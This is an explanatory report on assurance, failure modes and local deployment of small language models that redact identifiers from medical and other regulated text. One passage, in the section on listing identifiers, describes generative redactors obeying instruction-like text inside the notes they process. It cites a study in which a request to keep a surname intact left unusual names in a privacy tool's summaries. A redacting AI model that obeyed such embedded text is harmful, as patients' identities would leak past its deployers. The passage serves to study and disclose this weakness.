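# Assurance requirements for small on-premise models that redact and check regulated text

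## What is a text redactor, and what would count as assurance of one?

A text redactor is software that finds the parts of a document that could identify a person, such as names, dates and record numbers, and removes or replaces them. Hospitals run redactors over medical notes before researchers see them, and government offices and law firms use similar tools before they release documents. Early redactors relied mostly on hand-written rules and word lists. Many newer ones use language models, which are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text. Some of these models are small enough to run on a single workstation in the building where the records are kept. "Small" here means about a hundred million to a few tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

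Such a model makes mistakes at some rate, but the privacy rules don't specify an acceptable error rate. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can clear a text for release either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A hospital that wants to rely on a model therefore has to turn "it usually works" into a claim that someone else could check.

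### One note in four versions

Take an invented note:

> Ruth Adeyemi, MRN 4471903, seen at LGH on 14 March with suspected Bell's palsy. Left grip 4/5, so stroke not ruled out. Brother Tobias drove her in. Works as state poet laureate.

MRN stands for medical record number, LGH is the staff's abbreviation for their hospital, and 4/5 is a score for muscle strength. The hospital is a covered entity, the term for the health providers, health plans and clearinghouses that HIPAA binds. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, treats information as protected health information (PHI) when it concerns someone's health, care or payment for care and identifies that person, or reasonably could. Ruth Adeyemi's name is PHI when it appears beside a suspected stroke in a hospital's files, but not when it appears in a phone book.

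An identifier is a piece of text that points to a person. The patient's name, the record number and the date are easy cases. "Tobias" is also an identifier, because the regulation (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*) covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. "LGH" is harder to classify, because it points to a town only for readers who know the abbreviation. HHS warns that in-house acronyms lead people both to remove text needlessly and to leave in text that should be removed.

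The occupation is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies someone only in combination with others. "State poet laureate" plus the name of the state identifies one person. HHS discusses nearly the same case, a patient recorded as a former president of the state university, and concludes that a hospital aware of the entry would have to do more than delete the listed identifiers.

A careful human reader would mark six spans in this note, a span being a continuous stretch of text that counts as one identifier ("Ruth Adeyemi" is one span, not two). The marked copy is the gold standard, against which people score the software. A redactor that matched it perfectly would produce this:

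> [NAME], MRN [NUMBER], seen at [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] with suspected Bell's palsy. Left grip 4/5, so stroke not ruled out. Brother [NAME] drove her in. Works as [OCCUPATION].

Some redactors put in surrogates, realistic fake values, instead of placeholders:

> Helen Marsh, MRN 8820146, seen at NVH on 2 June with suspected Bell's palsy. Left grip 4/5, so stroke not ruled out. Brother Owen drove her in. Works as bookkeeper.

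And here is the output of a redactor that makes mistakes:

> [NAME], MRN [NUMBER], seen at [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] with suspected [NAME] palsy. Left grip [DATE], so stroke not ruled out. Brother [NAME] drove her in. Works as state poet laureate.

It took Bell for a person and 4/5 for a day in April, and it left the occupation in place as a residual identifier. The two standard measures come straight from counting:

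- Recall is the share of true identifiers that the redactor found: 5 of 6, or 83%. The miss rate is the remaining 17%.
- Precision is the share of its removals that were true identifiers: 5 of 7, or 71%.

The needless removals do some damage, since a researcher counting cases of Bell's palsy would now overlook this one. Missing the reference to the poet laureate is worse, because that detail alone may identify the person despite the other five removals. Recall doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives the reference the same weight as the brother's first name.

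Both numbers also depend on the counting rule. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) uses a headline measure that counts a span as found if the software touches any part of it. A redactor that deleted "Ruth" and left "Adeyemi" would get full credit for the name, so Burkin also reports stricter counts.

People make the gold standard, and it has gaps too. If the people marking the note had used a list that left out occupations, they would have marked five spans, and the faulty output above would have scored 100% recall. Occupations do get missed in practice. In a comparison on hospital notes in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), two of the automatic tools found none of the professions, while two human annotators found 74% and 48% of the profession text, though these percentages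 are rough because there were only 31 such spans. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that redactors and their gold standards had both missed.

When a redactor replaces names with surrogates, any real name it misses is hard to pick out among the invented ones because nothing marks it as real, as Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. This would protect Tobias, but it would do much less for a poet laureate, who would be recognisable even among invented names.

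### Redaction, pseudonymisation and de-identification

People use these words interchangeably, but they have different legal weight. Redaction only means taking information out. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as removing information for legal or security purposes, and even the faulty copy above meets that definition.

Pseudonymisation can be reversed. The hospital might replace "Ruth Adeyemi" with "Patient 0417" and store a table linking the two separately and securely. *Pseudonymisation*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, treats the result as personal data for anyone who holds the table, though it may be anonymous for an organisation that does not. The surrogates would also be pseudonyms if the hospital kept a list of which fake name stood for whom.

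Under HIPAA, de-identification is a legal status. A text that satisfies either of the two methods is no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with it. HHS says some risk of identification remains even when the methods are applied properly. A hospital may attach a code to the text so that it can find the patient again, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient. It could use "0417" from a random list, but not "RA1403", built from the patient's initials and a date.

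Ford and colleagues note that UK and EU law treats de-identification as a synonym for pseudonymisation, so de-identified notes are still personal data there. Text advertised as "de-identified" may therefore fall outside privacy law in the US but still be covered by it in the UK.

### Rules can be read, models have to be measured

Suppose one line of a redactor's code removes any seven digits that follow "MRN". Anyone who can read that line can predict what it will do with a new note. It will always remove the number in "MRN 4471903" but miss the one in "MRN 447-1903", and a reviewer can see that in advance and add a second line. Names have no regular format, so rule-based tools fall back on lists of names, and a tool whose list includes "Bell" may delete part of the diagnosis "Bell's palsy".

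A trained model has no line of code that shows why it kept or removed a name. Usually, people collect notes with the identifiers already marked, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the marks. A general-purpose language model may instead get written instructions and a few worked examples. Either way, the model decides what to do with "Tobias" through a calculation over millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from inspecting those numbers whether it will catch the name in the next note. People can, however, run the model on text with a gold standard and count its misses. Such a model is called a probabilistic redactor because its users can estimate how often it will miss an identifier but cannot rule out a miss. It may well give the same answer each time it gets the same note, but its users can't be certain how it will handle a new one.

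A redactor without a trained part would be simpler but would miss many more identifiers. Burkin's toolkit, DeidSharp, runs fixed patterns, a trained recogniser of names and places, and a local language model side by side, and replaces whatever any of them finds. On one set of nursing notes, the language model alone found 96% of the identifiers, compared with 26% for the patterns alone.

A model's written instructions also can't be treated as a rule, even though they are in plain English, because reading them doesn't show how the model will behave. Burkin had the language model review suspected identifiers and told it to keep any it was unsure of. When the review extended to the model's own findings, the model threw out about a quarter of the true identifiers.

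A measured result applies only to the text that was tested. Burkin cites a model trained on one collection of hospital notes that found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, where dictionary tools found 97%. Rules can also perform worse on new text. Ford and colleagues describe a rule-based tool whose recall reached 0.97 at best and fell to 0.76 or lower when researchers moved it to another language. But when a rule fails, someone can usually find out why and fix it.

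### What errors cost in other compliance work

The same contrast applies when a small model sorts text for other legal purposes, but the price of each error changes.

Brokerages have to monitor their staff's messages. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, tells firms in *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) to consider how to flag messages that may contain customer complaints, errors, orders or signs of misconduct. Missing such a message can leave a complaint unanswered or a fraud undetected. False alarms take up a qualified person's time, because FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal to conduct the reviews and leave written evidence of them. In the neighbouring field of money-laundering and trade surveillance, *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that over 95% of alerts are false, and an analyst reads every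 one. Most of those alerts come from older rule systems, not from language models reading messages. Still, a reviewer who clears nineteen false alerts for each real one may start to skim and miss the real ones.

In a lawsuit, lawyers hold back documents that attorney–client privilege protects. A false alarm withholds something the other side was entitled to see, or takes a lawyer time to correct. A miss gives the document to the opponent and can forfeit the privilege. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the federal rule, an inadvertent disclosure does not waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it. In *U.S. Home Corporation v. Settlers Crossing, L.L.C. et al* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland describes how a magistrate judge found that the holder had not taken all reasonable steps, and held the privilege waived for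 all but one of the contested documents.

Public bodies face a related task when they answer freedom-of-information requests, since US law lets them withhold internal deliberation that precedes a decision. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact*, had a nine-billion-parameter model mark such sentences in White House documents from the Clinton years. Its best version reached a recall of 0.80 at a precision of 0.54. In a set with 1,291 deliberative sentences, that means roughly 260 missed and nearly 900 others wrongly marked. They weigh recall above precision, arguing that failing to redact can do far more harm than suggesting too much. This is fair if an official reads every suggestion, but without that review each false alarm withholds a sentence that the public is legally entitled to read.

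### Assurance is about a claim

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Evidence, such as test and audit results, supports the claim through an argument that an outsider can follow. An assurance case is the file that holds the claim, evidence and argument, and NIST's glossary entry for *assurance case* also includes the explicit assumptions.

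The claim "Our redactor is 96% accurate" fails this test at the first step because it doesn't define the property. If accuracy means the share of words the software handles correctly, a program that removes nothing from a thousand-word letter with forty identifying words is 96% accurate.

If the vendor meant recall, a thousand notes with six identifiers each would still contain about 240 identifiers after redaction, and it matters a great deal whether those are dates or patients' names. The figure might rest on 24 identifiers found out of 25, or on 24,000 out of 25,000. It might come from a version of the software that the vendor has since replaced, or from another hospital's notes, which was the problem with the model that found 39% of names.

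Whether a redacted note is safe depends on who receives it. HHS gives the example of a researcher who has a relative in the data. The researcher might recognise that relative's case from a complicated series of operations on a person of a certain age and sex.

A claim that could be true or false would look more like this one, again invented:

> With 95% confidence, version 3 of the redactor, at its current operating point, leaves at most 1 in 200 patient names unredacted in discharge letters written at LGH in 2027. Only approved researchers working on the hospital's own machines read the redacted letters.

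The operating point is the setting that determines how the redactor balances missed identifiers against needless removals. Someone can check this claim by drawing a sample of letters, having people mark the names, and counting those the redactor left in. The claim stops applying if the hospital installs version 4 or emails the letters to a company. It also covers only names, so Ruth Adeyemi would need a separate claim about occupations. The standards bodies' document doesn't cover the details of how to measure a property or the assurance of a service in daily operation, and a redactor in daily use needs both.

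## Why do hospitals and regulated firms run small models on their own machines?

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so users have to send their text to the provider. An organisation downloads a local model as a file of weights, the numbers produced by training, and runs it on its own machines. Hospitals often use local models because an agreement or internal policy leaves them little choice, though cost and control over the model also matter.

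### Agreements and policies that rule out hosted models

The clearest example is MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital that researchers use under a signed agreement. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes MIMIC, explains in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) that the agreement prohibits giving third parties access to the records, including by sending them to another company's model through an API. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models instead.

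Despite the prohibition, the notice sets conditions for people who use a cloud service anyway. They must verify that the service keeps nothing, trains on nothing and lets no employee read the text. PhysioNet adds that even a promise of "zero data retention" may fall short because of logging or caching. Its earlier guidance, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), was looser and pointed users to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off. The 2025 notice endorses no platform.

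MIMIC's distributors have already removed the identifiers from its notes. If they still don't want those notes sent to a hosted model, a hospital has more reason to worry about sending its own notes, which still contain identifiers.

Regulatory restrictions ruled out outside services for patient data at Lausanne University Hospital, so Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, considered only open models of up to 24 billion parameters. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, a study of Stanford's clinical notes, also cite hospital rules that restrict sending protected health information to cloud services. Even where a hospital allows the use of cloud services, the work has to wait for institutional review and a contract, according to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026).

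HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose patient information to the companies that develop or host language models if they have the right contract. *Bridging the gap* (2025) says that both HIPAA and the EU's data protection regulation forbid these disclosures, which overstates HIPAA's restrictions.

### Sending out the identifiers in order to remove them

A hospital can remove the names from a note before sending it to a hosted model to summarise, but if it uses the hosted model to remove the names, it has to send them to the provider. For the invented note about Ruth Adeyemi, the provider would receive her name, record number and suspected stroke to return a copy without them.

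Under HIPAA, a covered entity such as a hospital may use protected health information (PHI) to create de-identified information, but may disclose PHI for that purpose only to a business associate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). A business associate is an outside company that handles PHI under a contract called a business associate agreement. De-identifying PHI counts as using it, according to HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate*, so the company may de-identify PHI only as far as the agreement authorises. A hospital that runs the redactor on its own hardware discloses no PHI at this step and needs no such agreement with a model provider.

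OpenAI, which sells access to hosted models, also argues that unfiltered text can stay on the user's device with Privacy Filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter redactor that anyone can download. A hospital could run a redactor like this before sending text to a larger hosted model, though the provider would still receive anything the redactor missed.

A model described as "local" may run in a rented cloud rather than on a machine in the building. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* describes an on-premises system, but Antwerp University Hospital kept the identifiable notes in its own secured section of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Oxford's hospitals did much the same for *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025). The hospital controls the model in this set-up, but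 Microsoft owns the hardware. A US hospital would still need a business associate agreement, because HHS guidance from 2016, as summarised by the law firm Hunton, requires one for any cloud service that stores or processes electronic PHI. A hospital that already keeps its records in a rented cloud gains less by keeping the model away from outside providers.

### Speed and cost over millions of notes

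The hardware is often modest. Burkin's toolkit ran a 26-billion-parameter language model on one workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) at Stanford timed a much smaller model that only marks identifiers, and the Antwerp group timed both kinds of model. The times per note below are averages, some calculated from totals.

| Source | Redactor | Hardware | Time per note |
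|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin | General language model, 26 billion parameters | One 16 GB graphics card | 0.4 s (nursing note), 7.5 s (discharge summary) |
| *MedDeID* | General language model, 8 billion parameters | One NVIDIA T4 graphics card | 38 s |
| *MedDeID* | Compact trained model | One NVIDIA T4 graphics card | 0.06 s |
| *MedDeID* | Compact trained model | Four virtual processors, no graphics card | 1.1 s |
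| Posada and colleagues (*TIDE 2.0*) | Compact trained model plus patterns | One NVIDIA L4 graphics card | 0.17 s |
| Posada and colleagues (*TIDE 2.0*) | Compact trained model plus patterns | 16 virtual processors, no graphics card | 1.4 s |

Note length and software vary between sources, so only rows from the same source can be compared fairly. In Antwerp, the compact model was 621 times faster than the general one on the same graphics card and 300 notes, though better software could narrow that gap.

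At Burkin's rate, a million nursing notes would take four and a half days to process, and a million discharge summaries would take nearly three months. The general model in Antwerp would need over a year to process a million notes, while the compact model there would need 17 hours.

Memory is the usual obstacle to running larger models. Burkin's model takes up 17.9 GB, so a fifth of it had to be kept in the computer's ordinary memory. Lausanne had three older graphics cards with 24 GB each, but they didn't support the number format that developers use to distribute many models. Converting the weights doubled their size, so part of that model had to go in ordinary memory too. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) describes running a 27-billion-parameter model without a graphics card. This works if the computer has enough memory, but it is so slow that it suits only overnight batches, and the experiment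 did not measure the quality of the output.

The most detailed cost estimate comes from SHIELD, by Posada and colleagues. Stanford's store of clinical text holds about 158 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. They estimate that running all of it through Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $694,000, while their own small model runs at "negligible marginal cost".

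Both sides of that comparison look exaggerated. About $670,000 of the hosted model's bill is for output, which assumes that the model writes more than three tokens for every one it reads. Reading the notes would cost only $24,000, so a shorter answer format could greatly reduce the total. On the local side, one card would need eleven months to process the whole store at the fastest rate in *TIDE 2.0*, and more than three years at the rate for ordinary notes. Ten cards might finish in one to four months, but Posada and colleagues have not tested the software on more than one machine. Running the model locally is probably still the better choice at Stanford's scale, but a clinic with five thousand letters would likely spend more on the hardware than on the hosted model.

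### Control over the model

A local model changes only when the organisation that runs it changes it. Burkin recorded the exact model file and server version, and three consecutive runs marked identical spans in the nursing notes. The provider of a hosted model decides which versions stay available and which settings customers can change. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, a study from Texas Children's Hospital, aimed to set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero for all eight of its hosted models, but one did not accept the setting.

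A hospital that has the weights can also inspect them, but inspecting the steps around the model is more useful. Before changing any text, *TIDE 2.0* stores the spans that the model marked, so a reviewer can check them first.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on local examples, has a clearer benefit. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a redactor called AnonCAT on 365 Oxford records. The share of phone numbers it found rose from 24% to 99%, because it had learned how the hospital writes internal extensions and pager numbers. But the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%, possibly because the new training overwrote some of the old. A hospital that fine-tunes a model therefore has to retest every category, including those that worked before.

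Most of these projects are evaluations, and there is less evidence from routine use. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) covers implementation as well as testing, for emergency records in Bordeaux. *TIDE 2.0* does not report a run over Stanford's whole store. *MedDeID* describes a service at the University of California, San Francisco, where over 600 researchers can use more than 130 million de-identified notes. That service uses Philter, a rule-based redactor, so its success provides little evidence about language models.

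### Banks, insurers and law firms

The measurements above all come from hospitals, but much of the reasoning carries over.

A bank that sends customers' emails to a hosted model takes on another supplier, which it has to vet and monitor. It also has to plan for the service failing or changing its terms, and its regulator will still hold the bank responsible for the customers' data. With a local model, the bank no longer has to manage a model provider, although it still depends on its hardware and software suppliers. Insurers have the same problem with more sensitive material, since their claim files often contain medical reports.

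A law firm's main concern is confidentiality. A client may refuse to let the firm use outside AI services even where the law allows it. A redaction model hosted by an outside company would also receive the passages that the firm plans to withhold from the other side.

Some organisations must also keep data within a particular country, a requirement known as data residency. A hosted service can promise to process text there, but the customer has to find out whether the service's backups and support staff are there too. An organisation that runs the model on a local machine can meet the requirement itself, provided it also keeps its backups in that country.

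Testing a redactor on nursing notes doesn't show that it will work on loan files or witness statements. OpenAI says Privacy Filter still needs human review in legal, medical and financial work, and testing on text from each field.

### What a contract can do instead

The main argument against running models locally is that US hospitals can often get permission to use a hosted one. According to Hunton's description of the HHS guidance, a business associate agreement must set out what the cloud provider may do with PHI and require the provider to meet HIPAA's security rules. The Texas Children's team sent real cancer notes to its hosted models through Amazon's Bedrock service under such an agreement, which barred keeping the text or training on it.

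Stanford did something similar to build its local model. Its researchers sent about 13,000 identified notes to Gemini through a cloud service, under a business associate agreement, and trained the small model on the identifiers that Gemini marked. This is called distillation. Once trained, the small model needs no outside service, but training it this way required Stanford to disclose the notes to one first.

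A business associate agreement cannot override someone else's terms, so it wouldn't entitle a researcher to upload MIMIC. It also relies on the provider's promises about things the hospital mostly cannot see, such as the logs and caches that concern PhysioNet. The hospital can penalise a provider that breaks those promises, but only after the notes have been disclosed.

### The work that moves in-house

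With a hosted model, the provider and the customer share the security work. According to the law firm ZwillGen, HHS considers whether a customer neglected its share of that work under the agreement. A hospital that runs the model on its own hardware has to do all of the work itself. The redaction server holds raw notes, so someone has to restrict access, install security updates and keep patient names from building up in log files.

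Good software reduces some of these risks. Burkin's detectors report an identifier's position but never its text, which keeps names out of the logs, and the program stops if any detector fails instead of releasing a half-cleaned note. Other risks depend on the staff. *TIDE 2.0* generates its surrogates with a secret key, and anyone who obtained the key could work out which fake name stands for a given real one. The hospital would then have to withdraw or reissue everything it had released under that key. A hospital with two overworked IT staff may well protect its notes less effectively than a large cloud company.

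Some organisations can't run models on their own machines. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* mentions dental schools and small research networks, for which the hardware alone may cost too much. *Bridging the gap* recommends local or hospital-owned hosting but acknowledges that this is often not feasible.

Hosted models need testing too, so having to test a local model is less of a disadvantage. In Oxford, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.95 on general tissue reports but 0.67 on X-ray reports of bones and joints.

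### Does a smaller model find less?

SHIELD reports a test at Stanford that compared a student model with its teacher, Gemini, on 1,381 notes with nine categories of identifier. With each category weighted equally, average recall was 0.90 for Gemini and 0.81 for the student, so the student's average miss rate was nearly double. The student did worse in every category, though the difference for web addresses could be chance. It missed 12% of patient names, against about 5% for Gemini. Both did badly on locations, with a recall of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.55 for the student.

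The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because a language model proposed the first set of identifiers for the gold standard before people corrected them, which could favour large language models in the comparison.

The gap also depends more on the model's size than on where it runs. Posada and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a downloadable model of about 120 billion parameters, and judged it comparable to Gemini. A hospital could run GPT-OSS locally, but would need far more hardware than for the student, which has 184 million parameters.

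Training for the task can matter more than size. In Lausanne, the best general models, given instructions but no examples, reached F1 scores of only 0.33 to 0.34 on identifiers, while a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Both kinds can run inside the hospital. In Oxford, Microsoft's hosted de-identification service came first overall, with a recall of 0.95, but a small, freely available model matched it on names. The general model Llama-3-8B had a higher recall, 0.99, by removing about twelve harmless words for every real identifier. Those tests date from spring 2024, and newer small models such as Burkin's do far better.

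A hospital that can use either kind of model therefore has a choice. Running the model in-house controls who sees the notes during processing, but it doesn't make the redaction more accurate. The 12% of patient names that Stanford's student model missed would still be in the text the hospital gave to researchers.

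## How do small local redactors work, and how do they fail?

When a local redactor leaves a name in a note, the cause depends on how its model produces an answer. Some models label every piece of the text, some list the identifiers they find, and some rewrite the whole note without them. Ordinary code then combines the results, checks them and inserts the replacements, and errors can occur there too.

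### Labelling every token

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a token classifier, which labels every token, or word fragment, of the note in a single pass.

According to the model card it published in April, OpenAI (2026) built the redactor by first training an ordinary language model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token. It then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that predicts labels, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on 128 tokens in either direction. The model uses only about 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for any one token, because each layer has 128 small sub-networks and sends each token to just four of them.

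Privacy Filter recognises eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the first token of a span, a middle token, the last token, or a token that is a whole span by itself. One more label, for "not an identifier", brings the total to 33.

Suppose the model splits "Ruth Adeyemi" into three tokens and assigns these invented probabilities:

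| Token | Begin name | Inside name | End name | Whole name | Not an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ade | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| yemi | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

Picking the most likely label for each token gives "begin, not an identifier, end", an impossible sequence that would leave "Ade" in the note. Constrained Viterbi decoding instead compares whole label sequences and excludes impossible ones. The sequence "begin, inside, end" scores 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.168, and the best permitted alternative scores 0.030, so the software removes the full name. A long note has too many sequences to try one by one, so the algorithm works through the text and keeps only the best sequence ending in each possible label for the current token.

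The decoder can also favour or penalise certain steps, such as starting a span or staying outside one. Six adjustable numbers control this and set the operating point. If "Tobias" has a probability of 0.35 of being a name and 0.65 of being an ordinary word, the decoder leaves it in the note. A setting that doubles the score for starting a span raises 0.35 to 0.70, so the decoder redacts the name. But with the same setting, it also redacts "Bell" in "Bell's palsy" if that word started at 0.34.

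Privacy Filter has no setting for adding a ninth category. It has no label for occupations, so it would remove "state poet laureate" only by mistaking it for something else. *RedactionBench* (2026), which tests redaction models, lists the model among the classifiers whose labels users cannot configure. A hospital that wants another category has to fine-tune it. Posada and colleagues found the same limit in two classifiers built for radiology reports, which scored zero on ages, locations and web addresses because they had no labels for them.

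Token classifiers also depend heavily on nearby words. OpenAI generated short English texts that contained an identifier either alone ("442 222 47571") or with a clue to its type ("This is my home landline number"). The table gives the share of identifiers that Privacy Filter found.

| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 32% | 92% | 57% |
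| Dates | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Addresses | 21% | 41% | 37% |

Few real documents contain only a phone number, but an extension that a nurse types at the end of a line is a similar case. Line breaks can also cause errors. When OpenAI split a web address across several lines, the model labelled two of the fragments as people's names.

### Listing identifiers for code to find

Burkin's DeidSharp uses a general language model, Google's Gemma 4, to list the identifiers in a note. The software cuts each note into pieces of 2,000 characters that overlap by 200, so that a name at a cut should appear whole in at least one piece. Each prompt contains instructions, forty short fictional notes with correct answers, and one piece of the real note. A fixed format restricts the model's output to a list of entries, each giving an identifier's text and type, such as "Ruth Adeyemi" and "name". Code then searches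 the note for each identifier and marks it for removal wherever it occurs as a whole word.

Because the model never edits the note, it cannot change a diagnosis. If it invents an identifier, the code won't find that text in the note and will drop the entry. But if the model miscopies a real name, for example as "Adeyami", the search also fails and the real name stays in the note.

A model's reply also has a length limit, so if a note contains many names, the list may be cut off partway. Software that accepted the partial list would treat the remaining names as ordinary text. DeidSharp splits the note in half and runs the model on each half, then stops with an error if an answer still doesn't fit. The input is limited too. The instructions and examples take up about 5,000 tokens, so Burkin enlarged the model's input window to avoid cutting any of them off.

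Some misses come from the code that filters the model's output. DeidSharp discards entries that Burkin judged permissible under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, including ages under 90, years on their own, and numbers of three digits or fewer. This step would therefore leave a three-digit pager number in the text even if the model had listed it.

Generative models can also fail by obeying text in the note that looks like an instruction, because they receive their instructions and the note as a single stream of text. Token classifiers don't have this weakness because they take no instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to rephrase a passage and keep the term "Adomite" intact, although Adomite is a surname. A privacy tool that later processes the conversation may obey the request and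 leave the name in. They tested this on Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising users' conversations without personal details, and found that unusual names could become four times as likely to remain in its summaries. Clio summarises chats, so this is not a rate for hospital letters, but a letter that says "please keep her maiden name on all correspondence" might have a similar effect.

### Training a small model on a larger one's answers

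With distillation, people don't have to label thousands of training notes by hand. For Stanford's small model, TIDE2-Sentry, Gemini listed the identifiers in each note, and code then searched the note for the listed text, much as DeidSharp does. The small model learned to reproduce the resulting labels token by token. OpenAI similarly used a GPT-5 model to label public text, with two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning effort.

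The small model learns the large one's mistakes. If Gemini misses a name or copies it with one wrong letter, the name is labeled as ordinary text in the training data, and the small model learns to leave similar names in place. Gemini's answers also didn't include its probabilities for each possible label, so the small model learned from doubtful cases as if they were certain. Posada and colleagues did not measure how many of the labels were wrong. Gemini also did badly on locations, though not as badly as the small model, so some of the small model's errors there probably come from Gemini's labels and some from its own smaller size.

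### Rewriting the whole note

When the system at Bordeaux University Hospital finds identifiers in an emergency-department note, it writes the note out again with "[XXXXX]" in their place. Otherwise it returns only the word "ANONYMOUS". Dorémus and colleagues first tried instructions alone, without success. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 6,100 notes paired with the correct output.

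Of 3,000 test notes, 935 contained identifiers, and the model failed to remove every identifier from 63 of them. For 29 of those 63, it output "ANONYMOUS". This mistake is serious because a system that relies on that output will release the original note with every identifier still in it, whereas a token classifier that misses "Ruth Adeyemi" may still catch the record number.

A model that redacts a note by rewriting it can also change its meaning. *PRvL* (2025), a study of language models as redactors, describes models that insert placeholders where there was no identifier. Dropping a "not" would be worse. If "stroke not ruled out" became "stroke ruled out", the meaning would be reversed with no visible sign of an error.

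Dorémus and colleagues checked for altered text with a score called BLEU. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU measures the share of those in the output that also appear in a reference text, then averages the four shares and deducts points if the output is too short. Identical texts score 1, and the Bordeaux model scored above 0.986 from the sixth round of training onwards.

However, changing a single word barely lowers a BLEU score. The test notes averaged about 440 characters, or roughly 75 words. Deleting "not" from a note of that length lowers the score only to about 0.97. An average of 0.986 could therefore include a change of this size in two notes out of five, although some of the shortfall presumably comes from misplaced placeholders. Everything outside the placeholders should match the original exactly, so ordinary code could apply a stricter check by comparing the two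 versions word by word and holding back any note that differs there.

### Rare names and local abbreviations

In all three designs, the model has to recognise that a word is a person's name. Pham and colleagues collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Adomite", for instance, is close to the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Across twelve language models, recall was 20–40% lower for these names than for common American first names.

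The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and real notes often contain more clues, such as "Mr" or a record number. Newer models also tended to do better. But clinical notes are full of the names of syndromes and bacteria, so a patient whose surname resembles one is at more risk there than in most other documents.

Token classifiers have similar trouble. The August version of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) still lists uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among the likely misses. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on criminal cases from which prosecutors wanted to remove signs of race before deciding on charges. The filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases.

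Abbreviations are also difficult, because letters like "LGH" don't suggest a hospital and a model trained elsewhere has probably never seen them used that way. In Bordeaux, 44 notes still contained a location after redaction, and 15 of those failures involved abbreviations or acronyms. TIDE2-Sentry found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes but 39% in another institution's. Posada and colleagues suspect that local vocabulary explains the difference, but they did not examine the missed names, and the two collections also differ in other ways.

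An old-fashioned list of terms works well for local abbreviations. A hospital knows what its staff call its buildings and clinics, and *TIDE 2.0* lets it add those terms without a graphics card or retraining.

### Combining detectors

DeidSharp removes anything that any of its detectors finds. Burkin measured each part of the system on 844 identifiers in nursing notes. The clinical tagger in the table is a token classifier that other researchers had trained on hospital notes.

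| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical tagger alone | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model alone | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Clinical tagger and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| Clinical tagger (places only) and language model | 97.9% | 74.7% |

Adding the tagger cut missed identifiers from about 37 to 11. Most of the gain came from places, where the tagger found 19 of the 23 that the language model had missed. But it also raised the share of removals that were needless from 12% to 43%. Using the tagger only for places kept most of the benefit with a much smaller rise in needless removals. Burkin used these same notes to adjust the software, so the figures may slightly overstate its performance.

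Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how many identifiers the union misses, because an identifier that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other. If the detectors failed independently, the union would miss 4.4% × 13% of the 844 identifiers, or about 5, but it missed twice as many.

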